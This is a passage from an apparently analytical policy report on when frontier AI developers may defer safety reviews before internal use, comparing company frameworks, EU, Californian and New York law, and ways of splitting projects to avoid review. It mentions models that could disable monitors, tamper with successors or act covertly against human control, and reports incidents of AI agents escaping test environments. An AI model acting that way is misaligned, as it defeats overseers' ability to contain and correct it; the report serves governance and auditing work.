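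Once a model reaches a capability level, staff write a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. A corporate governance body must find the case adequate before external launch. Version 3 extended this review to cover models before large-scale internal deployment, but only for the AI research levels.

At its High level, OpenAI has an internal gate for cybersecurity but not for self-improvement, while Google DeepMind has one for AI research but not for cyberattacks. If Larch were good at hacking but poor at research, OpenAI's rules would require safeguards before wide staff use and Google DeepMind's would not. Both companies have a good reason for the gate they chose, since a model skilled at hacking could disable the monitors and a model skilled at research could tamper with the next model. Neither reason counts against the other gate, so Larch's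 developer could adopt both.

Google DeepMind also has provisional levels for what it calls instrumental reasoning. A model reaches the first level when it understands its situation and can act covertly well enough that the company cannot rule out it undermining human control. As a safeguard, the company proposes automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning. It describes this part of the framework as exploratory, so an approver can treat the levels as a warning but not yet as a firm condition for approval.

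Google DeepMind has a separate set of recommended security levels, with stronger protection for models that could automate AI research than for most models that people might misuse. It directs these partly at the whole industry, arguing that strict security at one company achieves little if another leaves an equivalent model exposed. That argument holds for theft by outsiders but is less persuasive for sabotage inside a company, where the company's own controls determine most of the risk.

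### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

Meta published its *Frontier AI Framework*, Microsoft its *Frontier Governance Framework* and Amazon its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* in February 2025. xAI followed with its *Risk Management Framework* in August 2025. The table describes those 2025 texts. OpenAI and Anthropic issued new documents in 2026, so an auditor should check whether these four companies and Google DeepMind have done so too.

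| Company | Trigger | Condition at the gate | Effect before release | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | The model would significantly help with a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack (High), or uniquely enable one (Critical) | No release at High until mitigation lowers the risk | Only a core research team has access at High; development stops at Critical | Senior decision-makers |
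| Microsoft | High or Critical risk from weapons, cyber operations or autonomy | No deployment without sufficient mitigation | Early tests during training; development pauses if Microsoft cannot mitigate the risk | Executive officers or their delegates |
| Amazon | The model crosses a threshold for weapons, cyber operations or automated AI research | No deployment without appropriate safeguards | Tests during training, with the firm condition at deployment | Senior leadership |
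| xAI | Benchmark results, such as answering at least 1 in 20 restricted queries | Results must be within the limit for deployment | The numerical limits apply at deployment | Named owners of particular risks |

Meta's restriction at High is the clearest internal gate of the four. It limits which employees can use a dangerous model while the company works on mitigation, much like the conditional approval for twenty engineers on Larch. The other companies' firm conditions apply mostly to deployment. Microsoft's pause also applies to development, but only once someone concludes that mitigation has failed, which could happen well after staff start using the model.

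xAI's numerical limits are unusually easy to audit, since a reader can compare a score with a published number. Whether the number is strict enough is another matter. One of its limits lets a model give dishonest answers in just under half of the cases on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. An approver could confirm that such a gate had worked exactly as written and still have little reassurance about the model.

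### Anthropic, from conditions to reports

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has changed more than any of the other frameworks. Version 2.0, which took effect in October 2024, committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decided whether a model had crossed a threshold. If they could not rule out that it had, Anthropic had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

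Version 2 also contained something close to a rule for deferrals. If the full safeguards were not ready, the same two officials could approve interim measures that gave equal assurance. If that was impossible too, Anthropic had to impose stronger restrictions, which could include withdrawing a model or deleting its weights.

Anthropic finished one round of evaluations under version 1 of its policy three days after the three-month deadline, according to its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). The company judged the risk minimal and said the extra time had produced better tests. It responded to the missed deadline by lengthening the interval between evaluations to six months in version 2. The delay was trivial and rushed testing is a real problem, but doubling the interval was a much larger change than finishing three days late.

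A later amendment made Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard easier to meet without changing when it applied. On 14 May 2025, version 2.2 excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard had to withstand. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under state control. Eight days after the amendment, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that standard.

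Anthropic replaced the policy with Version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, along with a roadmap of safety goals. When it determines that a model in internal use falls within the policy's scope, it must publish a discussion of that model within 30 days. Its decisions about internal deployment are reviewed later. Version 3.0 still commits Anthropic to delaying development if it believes both that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

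The 30-day period starts when Anthropic makes its determination, which need not be the day staff start using the model. Suppose Larch's developer had the same rule. Staff begin using Larch on 1 March, and the company determines on 20 March that it is in scope. The discussion is due by 19 April, seven weeks after first use. The company could comply with the policy on this schedule even if Larch had damaged its code in the first week.

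Three revisions followed within about three months. Version 3.1 clarified the threshold for AI research and stated that Anthropic remains free to pause development even when the policy does not require it. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, request external review of risk reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May 2026, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons and refined how Anthropic issues updates on individual models between regular reports.

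None of these three revisions restored the general condition from version 2. As of 1 July, version 3.3 was the latest on Anthropic's list, and an auditor should confirm that it still is. The roadmap has changed since then. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished building an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters on 6 October, almost three months ahead of its target.

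Practice may be stricter than the policy here too. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on a review process before internal deployment, and the company had already applied such a check to Mythos Preview.

### The dispute over version 3

thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a list of charges against the company by Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate. Calvin's complaint about version 3 is that it "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when Anthropic cannot provide enough assurance about risk. He also objects to a separate compliance framework that, in his account, places no binding conditions on internal deployment.

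The main argument against version 3 is that a report may come too late. It cannot recover stolen weights or undo sabotage, and both can happen during internal use. The prior condition in version 2 also lets a safety officer point to a missing safeguard and argue that the policy requires a halt. Under version 3, the officer more often has to persuade colleagues to stop work that the policy permits, perhaps with a launch date approaching.

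Critics can add that a promise to stop matters most when it is hard to keep. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed an important threshold for AI research. Two weeks later, it replaced the policy that had originally specified what would follow from crossing it. This sequence gives outsiders a reason to discount any commitment that a company can rewrite as the trigger approaches. It doesn't establish a motive, since a rewrite of this size must have started earlier.

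Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and helped develop version 3, defends the change. He argues that one company halting may not make the world safer if less careful competitors continue, because the cautious company loses its influence over the technology and policy. He also thinks that rigid commitments are hard to write well years in advance. When a badly written one applies, the company has a strong incentive to decide that the model falls just short of the threshold, or that a weak safeguard satisfies the rule. In his view, ambitious but achievable goals will produce more safety work, and the public will learn more from candid reports than from a promise that insiders expect to reinterpret.

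The history of version 2 gives Karnofsky's argument some support. Anthropic introduced the insider exclusion just before the standard first applied, which is the kind of adjustment we would expect if he is right. Its difficulty with the AI research threshold also shows how a firm rule can end up depending on subjective judgement. The early roadmap results are weaker evidence. The automated red-teaming system was a demanding goal, and Anthropic met it early. But another goal it completed by April was only to launch some research projects, and it could have released a model without meeting either goal.

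Both sides could cite the risk report's disclosure in August that Anthropic's bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The gap must have opened by mid-September 2025, when version 2 was still in force, so a policy built on prior conditions had not prevented it. Version 3's reporting made it public, but only after the exchanges had taken place. Constantin notes that Anthropic also downgraded a verdict from February, which others could have relied on for six months.

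Karnofsky's strongest points concern what a company should promise to do after a bad result. They give much less reason to delay the review itself. A review before staff use Larch might take several days, which is a short delay compared with halting development while competitors continue. The developer could make that review mandatory and give a named person the power to refuse internal access, while still declining to promise a unilateral halt to all training. Anthropic's review before internal deployment may already work like this. But if it is only a company practice, Anthropic could postpone it without breaching the policy, so an auditor should ask where the requirement is written down and who can waive it.

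## What the law requires at each stage

A developer can amend its own framework but must still comply with the law, so anyone approving a deferral needs to know which legal duties have fixed deadlines and which ones the developer may schedule. In the European Union and California, most fixed deadlines fall at or shortly before external release, and New York's new law is similar to California's. For training and internal use, these laws mainly require a developer to have a plan, follow it and report on it. Lawyers disagree about whether EU law covers purely internal models.

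### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act places extra duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models "with systemic risk". These companies must assess and reduce the risks, secure their models and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models.

The duties apply to models released since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand information, get access to a model or order its recall, according to the Future of Life Institute. Enforcement for older models starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

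Most of the specific deadlines come from the Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the act. The code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The table lists the main duties in the code's safety chapter, based on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

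| Duty | Deadline | Can the developer postpone it? |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm a safety framework | Two weeks before the model goes on the EU market, or four weeks after notifying the Commission of the model, if that is sooner | No |
| Give the AI Office the framework | Five business days after confirming it | No |
| Complete a full risk assessment | Before the model goes on the market | No |
| Run lighter evaluations during development | At trigger points throughout the model's life | The developer chooses the points and must justify them |
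| Secure the model | Throughout its life | The developer may add protection in stages as capabilities grow |
| Give the AI Office a model report | By the time the model goes on the market | By up to 15 business days, under conditions |
| Reassess after a deliberate change that undermines the safety case | Before the changed version goes on the market | No |
| Send a first report on a serious incident | Two, five or ten days after learning of the model's involvement, for the harms described below | Only in exceptional circumstances |

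Suppose Larch's developer has signed the code and plans a European launch on Monday 7 September. It must confirm its framework by 24 August and finish the full risk assessment before launch. It could submit the complete model report as late as 28 September, but only if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith.

The company would also have to provide an interim report without delay. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable, what could invalidate this conclusion and how the company decided to proceed. It must describe any important ways the model changes the wider risk landscape, such as by introducing a new training technique that other developers could copy. The detailed test results, the description of the model and any reports from outside evaluators can follow.

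The extension therefore allows only late reporting. It would not help if Larch's hacking test were still unfinished on 7 September, because the risk assessment has to come before launch. An approver who sees "15-day EU extension" in a deferral request should check that only paperwork is missing.

Under the code, a company does not have to wait for the AI Office to approve its report before releasing a model. The company decides whether the risk is acceptable, and the Commission can challenge that decision afterwards. Governments sometimes get access to models by agreement. OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model before its enforcement powers began, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. A Commission spokesperson said at the time that the Commission would make sure it got access to Anthropic's Mythos, if needed, once it had those powers.

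#### Duties during development

Under the code, a company may proceed with development, as well as release, only if it has found the risks acceptable. It must also act if it can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, so it cannot always wait for a bad test result.

The company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, but the code constrains them. For the main categories of risk, the company must define measurable risk levels based on capabilities, including at least one level that the model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin for errors, such as tests that underestimate the model's capabilities. Kwon and Casper still list companies' freedom to set their own risk thresholds among the weaknesses of the EU rules.

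The company also chooses when to run the lighter evaluations. It can tie them to time, training compute, a stage of development, who can use the model, or which tools the model can use. Larch's developer could require one before the first training run with tools and another before anyone outside the test team gets an account. Skipping either evaluation would then depart from the framework it has given to the AI Office. The developer could amend the framework, but it would have to record the reasons and send the AI Office the new version within five business days. If the framework never included those trigger points, the developer could let staff use Larch without an evaluation, and it would not be deferring a required one.

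The rule on security calls for more protection as a model becomes more capable. That makes sense, but a developer that has not measured Larch's capabilities may not know how much protection the model needs. Postponing a capability test could therefore delay security work too, even though nobody has approved that delay.

#### Incident deadlines

A company that has signed the code must send its first report within two days if its model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights, and ten days for a death.

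The deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, so a five-day deadline would have ended on 25 July. Anthropic found its first three incidents on 24 July, so the same deadline would have ended on 29 July, even though the earliest incident dated from April. A company that reads its logs months late can therefore report an incident months after it happened and still meet the deadline. Deferring a review of test logs adds this delay to the interim exposure.

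Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has said that both companies reported incidents. But according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she also said that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing.

### Does EU law cover internal models?

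Larch is meant for sale, so the code's duties apply to it before launch. The company will have to explain in the model report how it decided to proceed with development, which gives the AI Office a way to ask about earlier stages. The law is much less clear about a model that the company will only ever use internally. In *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2026) calls this an open question and sets out the arguments on both sides.

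The act arguably covers internal use, because its definition of putting an AI system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". An AI system is a model together with the software that lets people use it. Larch's developer would therefore seem to be putting a system into service if it gave its staff in Dublin an internal coding assistant. The act also covers organisations in the EU that use AI systems, and systems elsewhere whose output people use in the EU.

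The act covers a model on its own only once a company places it on the market. Pistillo's main argument for covering internal use relies on Recital 97, part of the act's explanatory preamble. The recital treats a model as placed on the market if the company builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Staff can do little with a model until someone connects it to other software, so this reading would cover most serious internal use.

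The same recital contains a strong argument against coverage, which Pistillo quotes in a footnote. It says the duties for models do not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A tool that summarises staff meetings would probably fall outside the act. A model that writes most of the code for a company's products might count as essential, but the company could argue that its engineers would manage without it.

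#### The research exemptions

Article 2(6) exempts AI that a company has developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The act's preamble distinguishes this from product-oriented research, but the act defines neither term. Pistillo borrows a test based on the scale and purpose of the work from the EU's chemicals law. Under that test, a small model that researchers had given a flaw so they could study it would probably count as scientific, while a model that made the company's training runs more efficient would not.

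Pistillo acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous and plainly scientific, and the term "scientific research" in EU data protection law is broad enough to include privately funded work. It may also be impossible to know in advance whether a research result will end up in a product.

Article 2(8) matters more for deferrals. It exempts research, testing and development before a company places a system or model on the market or puts it into service, although exactly which activities this includes is unclear. Kwon and Casper cite legal scholars who warn that companies could avoid the act by structuring their work as research and development.

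Together, these provisions seem to exclude testing from the act but cover at least some internal use for real work. The legal boundary would then be internal deployment, which has no launch day. If Larch's developer called its first two months of staff use "extended testing", it might delay both the safety check and the point at which the law applied. An approver should look at what staff are doing with the model, whatever the company calls this period.

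#### The Commission's inquiries

The summer's test incidents have turned this into a practical dispute. Virkkunen discussed the AI Office's first requests for information with its scientific advisers on 9 October. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape, and that the AI Office had found the documents the two companies provided voluntarily insufficient. AWP reports that the Commission sent requests to more than 30 AI companies. On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and which cases affected Europe.

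On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month but might wait until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has therefore not formally found that the act covers these incidents.

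One theory, from a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico, is that the Commission would not apply the act's rules during testing but would apply them if a model escaped the test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. This would give companies a reason to contain their models well. But if the duties begin only when a model escapes, it is hard to see how they could require a company to check the isolation beforehand.

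Bloomberg's sources also suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That theory would create an earlier duty, but it conflicts more directly with the exemption for testing. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the act's duties on incidents and security apply once a model is on the market, and that the research model mainly responsible was never put on the market. The Commission may therefore find it easier to build a case around GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part but which OpenAI later released.

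Until this is settled, a developer takes a legal risk if it postpones a check solely because it believes the act does not cover the model. It should get legal advice on whether the act applies before anyone approves the deferral, since the head of safety may not be able to judge that.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 applies to companies that develop frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI models. Its main duties apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the National Law Review, these companies are already required to write, publish and implement a safety framework.

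According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must describe how the company assesses risks and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". It must also cover the security of unreleased weights and the risks from internal use. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* includes among these risks the possibility that a model will circumvent oversight.

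SB 53 requires a plan for internal use but leaves much of its content to the company and does not define "extensively". If the framework for Larch promised a hacking test before more than fifty employees used the model, the company would have to keep that promise, and skipping the test could be a legal problem as well as a breach of company policy. But if the framework promised only to "consider risks as appropriate", a regulator would struggle to show that a missing test broke the law.

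A company can also change the promises in its framework, which it must review at least once a year. It must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. The developer could therefore remove the hacking test on 1 March, open Larch to all its staff the same day and tell the public on 31 March. This change might be lawful, but an auditor should treat it as a waiver of the test and ask who approved it.

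Other duties have the following deadlines.

| Triggering act | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | Before or at the same time as deployment | The public, through a transparency report |
| Assessing catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company specifies | California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) |
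| A critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Cal OES |

Developers must publish the transparency report by the time of deployment, so they cannot defer it until after launch. The law does not require regulators to approve it. Every frontier developer's report must include the release date, the intended uses and a way for users to contact the company.

The summaries of internal risk are easier to delay. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation* (2025) describes the duty as sending Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The duty does not set a date for doing the assessments. If the company sends one summary on 28 February and opens Larch to staff on 1 March, the next might not arrive until the end of May, and it may contain little about Larch if the company has postponed the assessment.

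The penalties are also small for companies of this size. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. That is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any large developer, although a serious breach could involve more than one violation. They also narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to those that cause actual harm, so a near miss during testing may not need a report.

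### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. According to Kwon and Casper's comparison, it resembles SB 53 in most relevant ways. The Act explicitly covers internal use but does not define "extensively", and it requires quarterly summaries of internal use and an annual review of the company's framework.

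New York's act differs from California's SB 53 mainly in giving developers less time to report a safety incident to the state, 72 hours rather than 15 days. If both laws applied, Larch's developer would need to plan for the shorter deadline and might have to report an incident before it understood the cause. New York also requires developers to register, so the state will know which companies to ask about internal models, though not which models they have. Unlike SB 53, the act does not protect whistleblowers.

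The governor's office announced penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The governor signed the act on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, so a developer should check the final wording before relying on these details.

### A proposed standard for internal-use reports

Under SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code, companies may soon have to describe the same internal model to three authorities, each with its own format and schedule. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes a single reporting standard that would satisfy all three. A developer would write a report whenever it deployed a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and would have to argue in it that the model was safe to deploy.

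This would improve on quarterly summaries because the model's arrival would trigger the report. In the example above, the developer would have to make its case for Larch when staff got access on 1 March, instead of mentioning it to Cal OES at the end of May. To limit the work, the report could generally focus on the company's most capable or highest-risk internal model. The company would send regulators most of its information on insider threats in confidence, since publishing it could help someone planning an attack.

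The proposal is not law, and it would not solve every problem that Kwon and Casper identify. They note that both state laws require summaries but not the underlying test data, and give regulators no way to verify the summaries independently. A common format makes reports easier to compare, but a regulator would still depend on the company to say which model was its riskiest. An approver can best use the standard as a checklist. If the developer cannot yet write a convincing report on Larch, it probably should not defer the checks that the report would rely on.

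### Federal access in the United States

An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement, so under its terms a company could release a model without giving the government access.

Events that month make the framework look less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited its initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. That seems a fair description of the pressure on companies, although under a normal licensing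 system applicants would know what they had to prove.

Companies cannot plan around the administration's AI testing framework as easily, because as of early November the administration was refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). An outside auditor therefore has no public standard for judging a government test. Larch's developer should not defer its own hacking test on the assumption that officials will run an equivalent test during their 30 days.

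The withdrawal shows that the government can also impose a check after release. The government could stop customers from using Anthropic's models because the company controlled access to them. The same order would not work for a model whose weights anyone could download. The order came from a general power over exports, so complying with every AI law would not necessarily have protected a company from it.

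The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in Congress in September 2025, would create a more formal arrangement by letting regulators request a developer's code, training data and weights. Kwon and Casper point out that its enforcement provisions apply only once a company releases a system outside its own custody. Like most of the rules above, the bill would have its strongest effect at release.

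### Legal gates by stage

In this table, a legal gate is a condition the developer must meet before continuing. The duties in the EU column bind companies that have signed the code. The New York duties will apply if the RAISE Act takes effect as planned.

| Stage | Legal gate in the EU | Legal gate in the US | Reporting duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The company must find the risk acceptable, by its own criteria | None | Serious incidents |
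| Testing before release | Same for models meant for the market; the research exemption is in dispute | None | Serious incidents, though California may not count near misses |
| Internal deployment | Same for models meant for the market; coverage of purely internal models is in dispute | Only what the company's published framework promises | Regular summaries to California and New York |
| Limited release | Full risk assessment and confirmed framework, if the release places the model on the EU market | No safety approval required | EU model report; California transparency report if the release counts as deployment |
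| General release | Full risk assessment and confirmed framework | No formal approval, but voluntary federal access up to 30 days before | EU model report; California transparency report |
| Later updates | New full assessment before a deliberate change that undermines the safety case | No safety approval required | Updated EU report; new California report after a substantial modification |

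## Defining what is under review so that splitting cannot avoid it

Project splitting means dividing work so that no part triggers a review that the whole would trigger. A developer can do this deliberately or without noticing. If a rule requires a review of "a model" or "a version", someone has to decide where one model or version ends and the next begins. A developer that draws those lines narrowly may never have to review the project as a whole.

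Deferrals make splitting easier. Suppose one team trains Larch, another writes software that lets a model run commands, and a third connects the two to the company's code. One reviewer approves the model because it has no tools, and another approves the software because it contains no model. The third team gets a deferral until the parts are joined. Each decision is reasonable, but engineers then switch on the connections one at a time over several weeks, so no day is an obvious time for the postponed review, and it may never happen.

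To prevent this, the developer should define the unit of review before the work starts. The unit is the set of runs, models and versions that one sign-off covers. The developer should also name the event that counts as joining the parts, such as the first command that Larch runs on company code. The table shows five ways work can fall outside the unit.

| Form of splitting | Example | Innocent explanation |
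|---|---|---|
| Dividing compute between runs | Three training runs each stay below a limit that their total exceeds | The budget arrived in stages |
| Small successive updates | No single update is large enough to trigger a review | The team improves the model every month |
| Labelling work as research | Staff use a "research prototype" to build a product | The prototype turned out to be useful |
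| Deriving a smaller model | A small model learns from Larch and counts as a new, minor project | Customers want something cheaper and faster |
| Testing one checkpoint and releasing another | Testers examine the March checkpoint, but customers get the one from April | Tests take weeks, and training continues meanwhile |

The rules should apply regardless of motive, because an auditor often can't tell from the records whether a split was deliberate, and the interim exposure is the same either way. This also helps honest teams, who can follow the rules without having to defend their intentions.

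### Adding up compute across runs

Many rules use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a rough indicator of its capability. Suppose Larch's developer trains it in three successive runs of 4 × 10²⁵ operations, each starting from the weights the previous run produced. Each run is well below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in California's SB 53, but together they use 1.2 × 10²⁶, passing the threshold halfway through the third run.

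The definition of training compute determines whether the runs are added together. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, estimates typically cover only the final pre-training run and leave out later fine-tuning. A developer that followed this convention might count only one of Larch's three runs.

SB 53 closes this gap by counting compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law also covers a developer that has started training and intends to use enough compute to reach the limit. If the plan for Larch always included three runs, the developer would be covered from the first. If the developer says it decided on the third run later, an auditor should check the original budget and hardware bookings.

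A developer can apply the same principle to its own gates by counting the compute behind all the weights a model was built from. This is simple when one training run follows another but harder when a developer combines several models. If ten models, each trained with 10²⁵ operations, become parts of one larger model, the developer would add up their compute under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) and get 10²⁶. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, recommends counting only the largest component by default, which gives 10²⁵.

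Erben and colleagues argue that combining models in this way may mostly pool existing abilities without creating new ones. They acknowledge that a developer could hide compute by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones, but they knew of no evidence that this would become common. Their method may well estimate capability better, but summing the models' compute is a safer way to decide whether to hold a review, because overcounting leads at worst to an unnecessary one.

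### Comparing each update with the last reviewed model

Raw compute doesn't account for improvements in training methods, so some developers use effective compute, which adjusts the number of training operations for better algorithms and data. A model with three times the effective compute of its predecessor performs roughly as well as the predecessor would have with three times as many training operations.

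Suppose the developer's framework requires a new review when effective compute has grown fourfold. Larch 1 has had a full review, and the developer then makes two upgrades that each triple effective compute.

| Version | Growth since the previous version | Growth since the last reviewed version | Review due under a 4× trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larch 2 | 3× | 3× | No |
| Larch 3 | 3× | 9× | Only if the comparison is with Larch 1 |

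If the developer compares each version with the one before, it never has to hold another review, even though a third upgrade of the same size would bring the total to 27×. The baseline should therefore stay at the last reviewed model. Then the second upgrade triggers a review early on, once effective compute has grown by a third over Larch 2 (3 × 4/3 = 4), so the developer needs to book the review before that upgrade starts.

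Only a completed full review should change the baseline. If the head of safety defers the review of Larch 3, the developer should still compare Larch 4 with Larch 1. Otherwise, each deferral would raise the baseline, and a developer could grow its model indefinitely by deferring reviews.

Even a fixed baseline can miss a dangerous update if it measures only compute. Erben and colleagues cite a small model whose score on a test of school mathematics rose from 45 to 68 per cent after fine-tuning that used about 2 per cent of its original training compute. Fine-tuning on malicious code might produce a similar jump in hacking ability. The developer should also run a short set of dangerous-capability tests on each update and compare the results with those of the last reviewed model. Giving the model a new tool or making it available to a new group of users should trigger a review too, since either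 can increase the risk without any training.

### What the law treats as one model

In its guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission says that a model's life begins with the large pre-training run that builds its general abilities. It counts everything the developer does to the model afterwards, before or after release, as part of the same model. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission intends to base its enforcement on them.

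The Commission applies a different test to companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company becomes responsible for the result as a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, confirms that this threshold does not apply to the original developer. If Larch's developer spent half the original compute on an update, the result would still be Larch, whereas a customer that did the same would have a new model with its own legal duties.

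A customer may be able to avoid the one-third test by splitting its changes, because the guidelines do not explain whether two changes that each use a quarter of the original compute should be added together. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) also reports cases in which fine-tuning quickly had a material effect on capabilities with far less than a third of the compute.

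| Question | European Commission's guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Which training counts towards the limit? | Generally, all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions | The original run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and material modifications |
| Does the developer's own update create a new model? | No, however large the update | The law treats a "substantially modified" version much like a new model |
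| When does an update need fresh attention? | Assessment is continuous, with more thorough work before key decisions | When the change is substantial, by a method that a large developer sets out in its framework |

Both approaches prevent a developer from resetting its compute count by renaming a model, but they have different weaknesses in handling updates. In the EU, a company must meet some duties when it first makes a model available. If Larch 3 is legally the same model as Larch 1, its release may not trigger those duties again, so the continuing duty to assess risk has to cover the update. In California, a new version can require fresh disclosure, but the developer has a lot of influence over what counts as a substantial change.

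A numerical definition would leave less to the developer's judgment. SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed, would have treated a covered model as a new one after fine-tuning with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That threshold is easy to audit, but a developer could stop at 2.9 × 10²⁵ and start again. For its own gates, Larch's developer could use the Commission's broad definition, which preserves the model's history. It could then add a numerical trigger for new reviews, measured from the last reviewed version.

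### Recording each model's ancestry

These rules work only if the developer knows where each model came from. An ancestry record lists a model's parents, the changes made at each step, the compute added, any models that generated its training data, and the last ancestor to pass a full review. The record is most useful for derived models, research projects and checkpoints, whose names can be misleading.

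#### Smaller models

Developers often make smaller models by distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Suppose the developer distils Larch into Larch Mini using 5 × 10²⁴ operations. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission does not require developers to include the compute they spent training the teacher. Larch Mini therefore falls below the threshold, even though Larch is far above it.

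The Commission's broad definition might still bring Larch Mini within the same lifecycle as Larch. The guidelines mention distillation as one of the techniques that make it hard to tell where a model begins and ends, but they do not settle this case. A good reason not to count the teacher's training is that even a very weak student would then count as a frontier model.

A model's ancestry should therefore trigger testing, but it isn't proof that the model is dangerous. If Larch crossed the hacking threshold, the developer should assume that Larch Mini might too until it has been given the same test. The developer should also check Larch Mini's safeguards, since the model may have learned Larch's skills without learning to refuse the same requests.

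#### Research projects

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. But the Commission's guidelines treat essential internal use, as described in Recital 97, as placing a model on the market. A "research prototype" could therefore lose the exemption once engineers rely on it to build the company's products, although a court could disagree.

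Under SB 53, giving a model to an outside company is not deployment if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. An approver should ask for the evaluation plan and check whether the outside company is following it.

The Commission and Erben and colleagues both exclude the compute used for discarded experiments, since the weights do not end up in the finished model. If a team later resumes training from a discarded checkpoint, the compute used to produce that checkpoint should go back into the total. Similarly, the research label should describe how people are using a set of weights now, and lapse when someone uses those weights, or a model derived from them, for other work.

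#### Tested and released checkpoints

Suppose testers finish testing checkpoint 40 of a model called Larch, but the developer releases checkpoint 46 after two more weeks of reinforcement learning. The system card describes tests of "Larch", so a reader would assume that customers get the model the testers examined. Even without more training, the developer may compress the weights to make the model cheaper to run, and the released file would then differ from the tested one.

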